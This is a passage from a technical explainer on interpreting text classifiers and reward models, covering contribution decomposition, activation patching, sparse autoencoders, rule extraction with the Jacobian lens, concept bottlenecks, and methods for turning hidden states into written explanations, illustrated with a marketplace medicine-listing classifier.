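| Attention | (2, −2) | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Feed-forward | (4, 1) | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 20 |

The feed-forward network contributes most to "unsafe", followed by attention.

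The split covers only the position that the head uses, normally the last token. At the word "amoxicillin", an early layer may encode that it is a drug, but the split assigns that contribution to whichever attention layer later moves the information to the head's position.

### What normalisation changes

Most language models rescale the final hidden state before the output layer. Llama models divide it by its root mean square, $S$, and multiply each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

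$$s = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i w_i\, g_i\, h_i + b$$

The builder only needs to multiply the gains into $w$ once. The division is harder to remove because $S$ depends on the whole hidden state and changes with every message, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

In the toy model, $S$ is $\sqrt{(49 + 1)/2} = 5$. If the gains are all 1, the contributions become 0.2, 1.6 and 2.2, for a score of 4.0 and a probability of 0.98 for "unsafe". The contributions still add up exactly to the score, but they don't predict how it would change if a component were removed. Removing the attention output leaves (5, 3), and $S$ falls to 4.12. The score drops to 2.91, a loss of 1.09 instead of 1.6, because dividing by a smaller $S$ enlarges the remaining contributions.

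Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They calculated each head's contribution with $S$ held fixed, then compared it with the true change from subtracting the head's output just before the final normalisation. The two differed by an average of 49% of the true change. The error was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned to work without the division.

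Normalisation can also change the depth at which a score seems to appear. In the toy model, the running total is 1 after the embedding, 9 after attention and 20 at the end, so it passes half its final value only at the last step. Dividing by $S$ at each step gives 0.6, 4.2 and 4.0, so the normalised total passes half its final value at attention.

### Where the score appears in two reward models

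Nadaf applied these methods to Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two reward models with eight billion weights and 32 layers each. The test used about 695 pairs of responses per model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For every pair, Nadaf projected the residual stream after each layer onto the head's direction and recorded the layer at which the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final value.

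| Category | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

A depth of 0.90 corresponds to about layer 29 of 32. ArmoRM's depths were lower and varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM combines 19 scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf therefore used the average of the 19 directions, which only approximates what the model computes. The projections leave out the final normalisation, but Nadaf reports that applying it at every layer made little difference to the depths.

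The largest contributions also came late in the network. In both models, the last feed-forward network was among the top ten components in at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the three main categories. This shows where the score appears along the head's direction, but the model could have interpreted the response much earlier, at other positions in the text.

### Swapping one component's output

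To find out what a component does for the score, a researcher has to change it. The usual method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For the marketplace classifier, it would work like this:

1. Write a second listing that differs in one fact, such as "Leftover multivitamins, 20 capsules, sealed, free to collect."
2. Run the classifier on the multivitamin listing and save every component's output.
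3. Run it on the amoxicillin listing, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. Record the change in the score, then repeat for the other components.

If the score falls, the classifier needed that component's original output to tell the two listings apart. Patching in the opposite direction, from amoxicillin into multivitamins, tests whether one component is enough to raise the score. Because the listings share their layout and most of their words, neither test picks out components that respond only to these shared features. The choice of listings matters, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input or measuring success could lead to different conclusions.

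A component can make a large contribution to the score and still have no effect when patched. In the toy model, attention contributes 1.6 to the score of 4.0. Suppose that when the attention output is removed, the feed-forward network produces (6, −1) instead of (4, 1). The final hidden state is still (7, 1), and the score is still 4.0.

Real models behave partly like this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word and replacing its output lowers that score by 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found compensation in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Normalisation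 alone possibly accounted for 30% of it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied a task closer to classification, in which four models with seven to nine billion weights judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the gap between the scores for "true" and "false". The team changed the signal from these neurons in small steps and measured how 81 later units responded, chosen because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal, even in the unmodified model, and this effect shrank in proportion as the signal weakened.

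On this account, much of what looks like a backup component becoming active is a component that normally lowers the score lowering it less. A negative contribution may therefore be part of how the model normally limits its score, rather than evidence for the other label. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. They swapped signals between nearly identical statements, which probably changes $S$ less than inserting outputs from unrelated text.

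### Contributions that did not predict effects

Nadaf's main result is that a layer's contribution poorly predicted the effect of patching it. Nadaf patched each of the 64 attention and feed-forward layers in turn and computed the rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the effects.

| Pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
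| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each of the six correlations comes from a single pair of responses, so each mean is taken over three pairs, not 695. Patching every layer took about 30 minutes per pair, while computing the contributions took about ten seconds.

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward network made the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first had an effect of 30.31. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths make up for a late component but cannot replace an early one.

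Redundancy is unlikely to explain the result for the last feed-forward network, because no later layer can compensate for it. If we ignore normalisation, replacing the network's output at the final token with the corresponding output from the other response should have changed the score by exactly 5.60.

The patching procedure may explain the result better. It copies outputs position by position from the start of the text and stops where the shorter response ends. If the preferred response was longer, its final token kept its original output. The head uses only that token, so patching the last feed-forward network could not have changed the score. In the first layer, the same procedure overwrites most of a response with outputs from different words. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness, which suggests the patch scrambled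 the text.

Nadaf's correlations are therefore weak evidence of how often contributions mislead. The evidence on self-repair is a better reason not to assume that a large contribution means a large effect. A builder could run a fairer test with a few dozen pairs of listings that have the same number of tokens and differ in one word, patching the final position separately from the others.

Another of Nadaf's results mostly follows from the algebra, although it looks causal. Nadaf estimated directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and added varying amounts of each to the hidden state. Skywork's score rose linearly, by about 1.0 per unit of agreement. By default, the library adds the concept at the last layer, where each unit of a direction $v$ must change the score by $w \cdot v$, again apart from normalisation. Consistent with this, the slope for all six concepts was 2.8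 to 3.0 times the concept's alignment with the head.

### Features that line up with the head

A moderator can't do much with the news that layer 31 contributed 2.2. A sparse autoencoder can split the hidden state into pieces that are easier to describe. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features out of many thousands. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $v_i$, and $c$ is a constant vector, the score becomes

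$$s \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot c + b$$

with the same complication from normalisation. The number $w \cdot v_i$ is the feature's alignment with the head. A builder can compute it for every feature and sort the list without running the classifier on a single message. If a feature that responds to web addresses ranks near the top for "unsafe", the classifier may be using a shortcut. The builder then has to check how often the feature is active, since one that never appears can't change a label. Nadaf proposes this ranking but did not try it.

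In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cut Llama models off at the middle layer, inserted a trained autoencoder and put the head directly on its features, so that each feature has one visible weight. In the larger version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once. A feature that responds to harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one labelled "ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.00071. The model scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with more parameters, so the readable head didn't reduce accuracy there.

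However, the labels need checking. GPT-4o wrote them after seeing texts that activate each feature, and one of the texts for the feature labeled "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If that feature partly tracks polite closing lines, it could raise a response's score for the wrong reason.

Features can also be chosen without measuring their alignment with the head. *SAFER* (2025) selects those whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses, but that difference may not affect the head's score. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the hidden state just before the label, then removed one feature at a time and counted how many labels changed. They counted separately for texts in which the feature was active, because an average over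 all texts can hide a rare feature that decides the label whenever it appears.

Even features with large effects leave part of a score unexplained. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised that answer's score, but removing the four related features cancelled only part of the gain.

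### Tracing the score to words

A reviewer may find it more useful to know which words of a listing raised its score. Integrated gradients is one way to estimate this. It starts from a neutral input, such as a row of padding tokens, and moves in small steps towards the real one. If $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $e'_i$ its neutral replacement, the word's share is

$$(e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + t\,(e - e')\big)\,dt$$

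The shares add up to the difference in score between the real and the neutral input. They depend on the choice of neutral input, and the steps between the two inputs don't correspond to any text a person could write.

A simpler test is to delete a word, run the classifier again and record the change in score. This measures a real effect, but, as with components, it can miss a word's importance when another word is redundant with it. Suppose a listing contains both "amoxicillin" and "antibiotic" and scores 4.0. If deleting either word leaves 3.8 and deleting both leaves −1.0, testing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. Deletion can also produce ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data, so replacing "amoxicillin" with "multivitamins" is usually a better test.

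Simple edits like these are also the baseline for more elaborate tools. A commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* asked whether its features revealed more than reading the highest-scoring examples and editing them by hand. The author argued that they could, but had not made the comparison.

Contributions and word scores show a moderator where a score came from, but they don't give an argument for the label. If most of the amoxicillin listing's score comes from the word "free", the moderator has good reason to suspect a shortcut, because the policy bans paid offers too. If it comes from "amoxicillin", the classifier is at least responding to the right word. The moderator still has to work out that amoxicillin needs a prescription and that the ban covers gifts, because neither step appears in the numbers.

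## Extracting short rules from a finished classifier

Word scores explain one listing at a time. A moderation team may also want a short rule that covers every listing, such as "unsafe if the text suggests a prescription and doesn't suggest vitamins". Rule extraction tries to find a rule like this that predicts the classifier's own labels.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose the marketplace classifier wrongly labels a listing for multivitamins "unsafe". A rule that repeats this mistake describes the classifier well but the policy badly. Researchers therefore report both fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rule gives the classifier's label, and accuracy, the share on which it gives the correct label.

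*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes Trepan, a program that extracts a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label, from a trained neural network. Trepan builds the tree from the network's labels for the training examples and for new examples that the program generates. On four datasets, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. Trepan's trees were also more accurate than trees that standard methods had learned from the true labels.

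A rule can be accurate without matching the classifier closely. On recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7% of examples. When there are only two labels, one side must be right whenever they disagree, so these figures also show how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeats. If $F$ is the fidelity, $A$ the rule's accuracy and $E$ the classifier's error rate, that share is

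$$\frac{F - A + E}{2E}$$

The figure is 40% for promoters, so the tree is a poor guide to where the network fails. It is 83% for a dataset of votes in Congress.

Trepan makes up examples by choosing a random value for each feature, which would produce gibberish if the features were words. Rules about which words appear also miss a listing that describes a drug without naming it. A newer approach takes the features from the classifier's hidden states instead.

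### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a hidden state from a middle layer without accounting for the later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the effect of those layers before reading the state.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising the third number in a hidden state by 0.01 raises the fifth number in the final hidden state by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The team averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, taking the effect of each position $t$ on itself and on every later position $t'$:

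$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state from layer $\ell$ by this matrix, then applying the usual normalisation and the unembedding $U$, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{softmax}\left(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The top tokens are those that the hidden state tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

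The lens gives a ranked list of single tokens without the relations between them. For the tramadol listing, it might show "pharmacy", "veterinary" and "sell" without indicating who may sell to whom. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it approaches the model's output in the last layers. The lens's matrix also depends on every later layer, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, so a builder must recompute it after fine-tuning.

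### From words to a rule

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, used the lens to find short rules for fine-tuned classifiers. Their main experiments used a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights and 24 layers, which they fine-tuned separately for each task. For the sentiment of tweets, the method works like this:

1. Run the finished classifier on 2,400 tweets and record its labels.
2. At each token of a tweet, in each of the last ten layers, keep the three highest-scoring words. Throw out words that come from the prompt or name the labels, such as "sentiment" and "positive".
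3. Pool the remaining words for each tweet. A word counts as on if it came up anywhere in the tweet, and off otherwise.
4. Drop words that are on in fewer than 3% of tweets. Rank the others by how much more often they are on for one predicted label than for the other.
5. Keep the top 16 and fit a rule that predicts the classifier's label from them.

Suppose "bad" is on in 60% of the tweets that the classifier labels negative and 10% of those it labels positive. The gap is 0.5, and a rule using this word alone would match the classifier on 60% of the negative tweets and 90% of the positive ones, an average of 75%. Ranking words one at a time ignores overlap between them, but finding the best set is computationally intractable in general. Ranking seems to lose little fidelity, at least for small sets. With two words per task, the ranked pairs averaged 81.1% fidelity, compared with 82.1% for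 the best pairs from an exhaustive search.

The rule can take two forms. A scorecard gives each word a weight $w_j$ and adds up the weights of the words that are on:

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and the label is positive when $z$ is above zero. The other form is a Boolean rule, which joins up to five words with AND, OR and NOT.

One test tweet reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", and the classifier labels it negative. The words "bad", "worse" and "amazing" are all on, although only "bad" appears in the tweet. The lens finds "amazing" at the token positions of "soooo". On the scorecard, "amazing" counts towards a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it, for a total of −2.255. The Boolean rule gives a positive label only if "bad" and "worse" are off, so it also labels the tweet negative.

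The lens may have picked up only that "Soooo" often comes before praise, so its output doesn't show that the model found something amazing about the film. Similarly, "NOT bad" in a Boolean rule means only that "bad" never reached the top three, not that the tweet says something is good.

### How closely the rules match

The table shows results for scorecards on texts held out of training. The word-list column gives results for a scorecard built the same way from 16 words in the text itself.

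| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity, one variable | Fidelity, 16 variables | Fidelity, word list | Classifier's errors repeated, 16 variables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam in text messages | 98.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 3 of 6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 90.5% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% | 39 of 57 |
| Formality | 94.8% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 24 of 31 |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% | 21 of 33 |
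| Toxicity | 85.5% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% | 62 of 87 |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% | 37 of 67 |
| Average or total | 92.0% | 76.7% | 88.8% | 71.7% | 186 of 281 |

For comparison, always giving the classifier's most common label would match it on 50% to 57% of texts. The five-word Boolean rules matched it on 86.0% of texts on average, so being shorter reduces their agreement with the classifier only a little.

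The rules aren't just keyword lists. When a variable was on, its word appeared in the text only about a tenth of the time, and scorecards that ignored the cases where it did appear still averaged 88.6%. Results were similar for six models with up to about four billion weights, on four of the tasks.

Sarcasm was much harder. Even 64 variables reached only 82.8%, perhaps because sarcasm depends on how words relate to each other and the rule uses only a list of words. On HateXplain, which has three classes of speech, the 16-variable scorecard matched the classifier on 66.0% of texts, barely more than the word list's 65.3%.

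### A rule for the classifier or for the task

An accurate classifier mostly gives the true labels, so a rule that captures the task will match it most of the time. The classifier's mistakes help distinguish a rule that captures the classifier from one that only captures the task. From the figures in the table, the scorecards matched the classifier on 90.0% of the texts it got right but only 66.2% of those it got wrong. The word lists matched 50.9% of the mistakes, about the same as the half expected from guessing between two labels.

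Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 variables and refitted the weights to the true labels. Average fidelity went from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the classifier's mistakes, a difference of seven texts from the earlier scorecards. The weights therefore seem to reflect the task about as much as they reflect this particular classifier.

The refitting test is weaker than it looks, though, because three quarters of the texts used to fit the rules were the classifier's own training examples. It had probably learned the right labels for nearly all of them, so the two sets of targets would have been almost identical. A better test would fit the rules to texts the classifier hadn't trained on, where it makes more mistakes. Trepan's made-up examples serve a similar purpose.

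The variables may also carry some of what is specific to the classifier, since they come from its hidden states. If a harmless comment activates the "hate" variable, any sensible weights will push the score towards "toxic". A builder could check this by training a second classifier on the same labels and taking the variables from its hidden states instead. If the rule repeated just as many of the first classifier's mistakes, those mistakes would reflect difficult texts more than anything peculiar to the first classifier.

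In another experiment, fidelity rose even though the description of the hidden states got worse. The team trained a small encoder with 33 million weights to predict the 16 variables directly from the text, then applied the same scorecards. The encoder got all 16 right on only 18.4% of texts, but average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. For the "soooo bad" tweet, it dropped "amazing" and added seven more negative words, which lowered the score to −8.782 but left the label the same.

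When the encoder also learned from the classifier's probabilities, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the encoder predicted the variables slightly less accurately. That might be acceptable to a team that only needs a substitute for the classifier that takes little compute, but fidelity alone isn't a reliable guide to why the classifier chose a label.

### Deleting the words behind a variable

Fidelity only measures agreement between the rule and the classifier, so the team also tested whether a rule could predict how an edit would change the classifier's score. For each text, they took the variable that contributed most to the rule's score and deleted the words where the lens had found it. They then checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. As a comparison, they deleted the same number of random words.

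In one toxic comment, the lens returned "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words moved the classifier's score from 7.00 to −6.13 and changed its label to "non-toxic". Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the label.

Averaged over the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction for 61% of the targeted deletions and 48% of the random ones. The gap between targeted and random deletions was 6.7 points on sarcasm and 21.5 on toxicity, and its 95% interval excluded zero on every task. The rules therefore locate words that matter to the classifier, but they get the direction wrong in about two texts out of five. The test covered only 63% of the texts because it needed an active variable and words that could be deleted without removing half the text.

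Deleting "dark" and "shameless" changes much more in the model than the variable "hate", so this test can't show that the classifier uses that variable. Activation patching could test that more directly, but work on the lens itself gives reason to doubt that the classifier uses it. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But the model still wrote in Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage, even though the lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases.

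They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model then answered almost no two-step questions correctly, but its sentiment classification was essentially unaffected. Sonnet is much larger and was not fine-tuned this way, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that "bad" and "worse" might reliably accompany a negative label without helping to produce it.

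### Using the method with a classification head

All the classifiers that Gao and colleagues studied generate a label token. The prompt ends with "Decision:", and the model produces 1 or 0 through its original unembedding. LoRA training changed the layers beneath the unembedding, and the lens could still use it to turn hidden states into words.

A builder can still compute the Jacobian matrix for a classifier with a head, because the matrix relates one hidden state to another and doesn't require an unembedding. To get words, the builder would have to restore the base model's unembedding. If the layers stayed frozen while the head trained, the words should be as readable as they were in the base model. If training changed the layers, the hidden states may no longer work with the old unembedding, as in the model that ended up writing "Pom Pomuppy". Even if the words are readable, the head may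 not depend on them.

The builder could instead multiply the transformed hidden state by the head's direction $w$. This estimates how strongly each position pushes the score towards "unsafe", but gives only a number, with no corresponding word.

### Variables from a sparse autoencoder

The rule-fitting steps don't require a lens. On four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues repeated them with features from a sparse autoencoder and with words from the logit lens.

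| Source of the 16 variables | Average fidelity |
|---|---:|
| Sparse autoencoder | 91.7% |
| Logit lens | 90.8% |
| Jacobian lens | 89.9% |
| Words in the text | 68.0% |

The Jacobian lens had slightly lower fidelity than the other two internal sources, but its variables were easier to read. Of its 64 variables, 63 were complete English words, compared with 24 for the logit lens, which also produced fragments such as "pekt". Autoencoder features come without names, so someone has to label them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool for labeling them in finished classifiers and demonstrates it on a news classifier with 6,144 features.

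An autoencoder suits a classifier with a head better because it needs no unembedding. Le Bail and colleagues tested their version, ClassifSAE, on two encoders with heads and five decoders. They train the autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the original model's labels from a few of the features, which they limited to 20. This concentrates the information relevant to the label in those features. An extra penalty discourages features that are active in more than a tenth of the texts.

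When they replaced the hidden state with a reconstruction from those features, about 96% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. This figure isn't comparable with J-Miner's 88.8%, because the rest of the original classifier still turns the reconstruction into a label and the features can vary in strength. J-Miner's rule has to produce the label itself from 16 on-off values.

ClassifSAE offers a more direct test of influence than deleting words, because removing a feature leaves the text unchanged. Removing a feature changed the label in 10% to 18% of the texts where it was active, depending on the model. HI-Concept, an older method trained to find influential directions, changed the label in 34% of such texts on one encoder. But its concepts were active in 39% to 62% of texts, and the texts that shared a concept had less in common. A builder may therefore have to choose between concepts with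 large effects and concepts that people can name.

### Building the readable layer in

J-Miner and ClassifSAE work on an already trained classifier. A concept bottleneck model is instead built with a layer of readable concepts that every decision must pass through. For the marketplace, the concepts might be "needs a prescription", "seller is a pharmacy" and "buyer is a veterinary practice".

*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) trains such a model in two steps. First, a layer with one neuron for each concept in a list learns to match the concepts' scores. Then a linear layer learns to turn the neurons' values into labels, with a constraint that keeps most of its weights at zero. Negative neuron values are also set to zero, because they could mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

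Other versions differ in where the concepts and scores come from. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to score every concept for every text, which *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) says limited them to samples of 250 texts. A hate speech classifier in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives as concepts because people can easily check whether an adjective fits a text. Many designs have a single concept layer near the output, according to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which places concepts at several layers instead.

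The last step of a bottleneck model needs no fidelity score, because the readable weights are the ones that produce the label. But the builder has to choose this design before training. Converting an existing classifier would create a new one, possibly with different mistakes.

The neurons' names can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Margeloiu and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues, on concepts that drift from their intended meaning or carry hidden information about the label. A neuron named "needs a prescription" might also respond to "free to collect" if most of the free listings in the training data offered leftover medicine. A builder can check by changing "free to collect" to "£5" in the amoxicillin listing. The drug still needs a prescription, so the neuron's value should stay the same.

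## Obtaining a written explanation from a finished classifier

A seller whose listing is removed will want to know why, and a scorecard of 16 words explains little. The classifier that removed it may never have learned to write reasons. A builder can still get a sentence or two about each decision, but has to know whose reasoning those sentences describe.

A classifier trained only on labels correctly marks the earlier listing, "Leftover amoxicillin, 20 capsules, sealed, free to collect", as "unsafe". Suppose nearly every free listing in the training data offered leftover medicine, so the classifier reacts to "free to collect" and hardly at all to the drug. It would allow the same capsules at £5 and block a free box of multivitamins. A faithful explanation of the "unsafe" label would have to mention that the capsules are free.

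| Procedure | What it requires | Whose reasoning it reports | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the classifier | Weights that can still write prose | The fine-tuned model's, after the decision | Repeats the label, or gives a conventional reason |
| Switch off the LoRA adapter and ask the original model | An adapter stored apart from the original weights | The original model's | Lacks everything that fine-tuning added |
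| Ask a separate model | Only the listing and the label | The separate model's | Can defend either label fluently |
| Translate the hidden states into text | Access to the hidden states and a trained translator | The translator's account of what a hidden state contains | Invents details, and rarely connects the content to the label |

### Asking the classifier itself

The simplest method is to add "Why?" after the label and have the same model continue generating text. A classifier that outputs its label as a token may answer "unsafe" again, much as the mT5 model answered trivia questions with "True" or "False". A classifier with a classification head needs its original unembedding layer restored before it can generate text, and the layers beneath may no longer work with it.

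Suppose the classifier can still write, and it writes "Amoxicillin is an antibiotic that needs a prescription." Attention gives it access to hidden states from the pass that produced the label, so it can use information about "free to collect". But label-only training never rewarded the model for reporting it, and the sentence about prescriptions is the explanation most people would write.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared such explanations with the measured effect of each input. They prompted three models with seven to nine billion weights to estimate whether borrowers would repay their loans, based on 21 facts such as income and interest rate. They measured how much each fact mattered using SHAP, which swaps facts in and out in different orders and averages the changes in the estimate. This took about 440 runs per application,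 or 110,000 for the 250 applications they sampled.

The models' explanations often disagreed with the measurements, perhaps partly because of how the questions were posed. One prompt asked whether a given fact would help or hurt a loan application, but didn't include an application. The model could therefore only give a general view of lending, which may not match how it treats a particular borrower.

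A model might still have better access to its own reasons than an outsider. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict Qwen's behaviour, then swapped the models' roles. In both cases the outsider predicted as well as the model itself. They note that Li and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test with planted hints, so the question isn't settled.

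They also trained models to write open explanations of their behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped other, weak language models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't occur. Training a classifier to explain itself could therefore make its explanations more specific without making them more reliable.

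### Switching off the adapter

LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so a builder can turn the adapter off to recover the original model's writing ability. The original model then reads the listing and the classifier's label, "unsafe", and writes a reason for the label.

The classifier computes with $W + BA$ (leaving out the scaling factor), but the explainer computes with $W$ alone. Everything the classifier learned in fine-tuning, including its reaction to "free to collect", is in $BA$. The original model can explain why a listing for amoxicillin might be unsafe, but it doesn't contain the learned reaction that produced this label. The same is true if the builder fully fine-tuned the classifier and kept a copy of the original.

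The original model is more useful as a comparison. A builder can have it label the listing before showing it the classifier's label. If the original model chooses "safe" and the classifier chose "unsafe", a moderator should be suspicious of the original model's explanation for "unsafe", because it would not have chosen that label itself. Even if the labels agree, the two models may have different reasons, as they do for the amoxicillin listing.

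### Giving the label to a separate model

A separate model needs only the listing and the label to write an explanation, so this procedure works even for a commercial classifier whose weights are secret. But Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this arrangement. A larger model will usually write a better argument, but nothing ensures that the argument reflects how the classifier chose the label.

The procedure works much better if the separate model can run experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automatic investigator that looks for odd behaviour in a chat model, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The resulting explanation was that the parameter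 names had misled the model.

Each investigation cost about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. A classifier is easier to investigate because it normally gives the same score every time, so one run per edit is enough. Running ten edited messages would take 0.4 seconds at the 0.04 seconds per message estimated earlier for an eight-billion-weight model. The investigator could find, for example, that changing "free to collect" to "£5" reverses the label. Its explanation would still be post hoc, but it would be based on the classifier's behavior.

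### Asking questions about a hidden state

The remaining procedure tries to put the classifier's hidden states into words. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a task called LatentQA, in which a language model receives hidden states as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about instructions given to a chatbot, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the model had to produce the words just before or after the passage that the hidden states came from.

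The question contains a placeholder token for each hidden state. If $u$ is the placeholder's own vector in an early layer and $v$ is the hidden state to explain, the oracle replaces $u$ with

$$u + \|u\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. If $u$ has length 10 and $v$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle adds (6, 8). Rescaling in this way lets one oracle read hidden states from different layers and models.

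An oracle trained on an original model can also read fine-tuned copies of it. One test used models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for inspecting hidden states. In another test, the oracle received the difference between the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and its original on the same harmless prompt. It could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. With a LoRA classifier, a builder could compute this difference by running the same listing with the adapter on and then off.

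However, the oracles often guess wrong and give no sign of doubt. Their answers also depend on how a question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about ten points either way. A question such as "Did the word 'free' matter?" also suggests an answer, and the oracle can elaborate on that answer regardless of what the hidden state contains.

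### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method does without questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a hidden state. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. Training has four steps:

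1. Run the original model, whose weights stay frozen, on a large collection of texts. Save hidden states from one layer, usually past the middle, and scale each to length one.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read short passages and summarise what a model would need in order to predict the next words. Train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the summaries.
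3. For each new hidden state $h$, let the verbalizer write several descriptions. The reconstructor turns each description $z$ into a vector $r(z)$, and the description earns a reward of $-\|h - r(z)\|^2$.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the better descriptions more likely, and train the reconstructor on the same pairs to reduce its error. Then return to step 3 with new hidden states.

If three descriptions of one hidden state have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training favours the one with 0.2 and discourages the one with 0.4. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's language close to its starting point. The summaries in step 2 matter too, because in early runs without them, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

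The team tracked progress by the share of variance explained:

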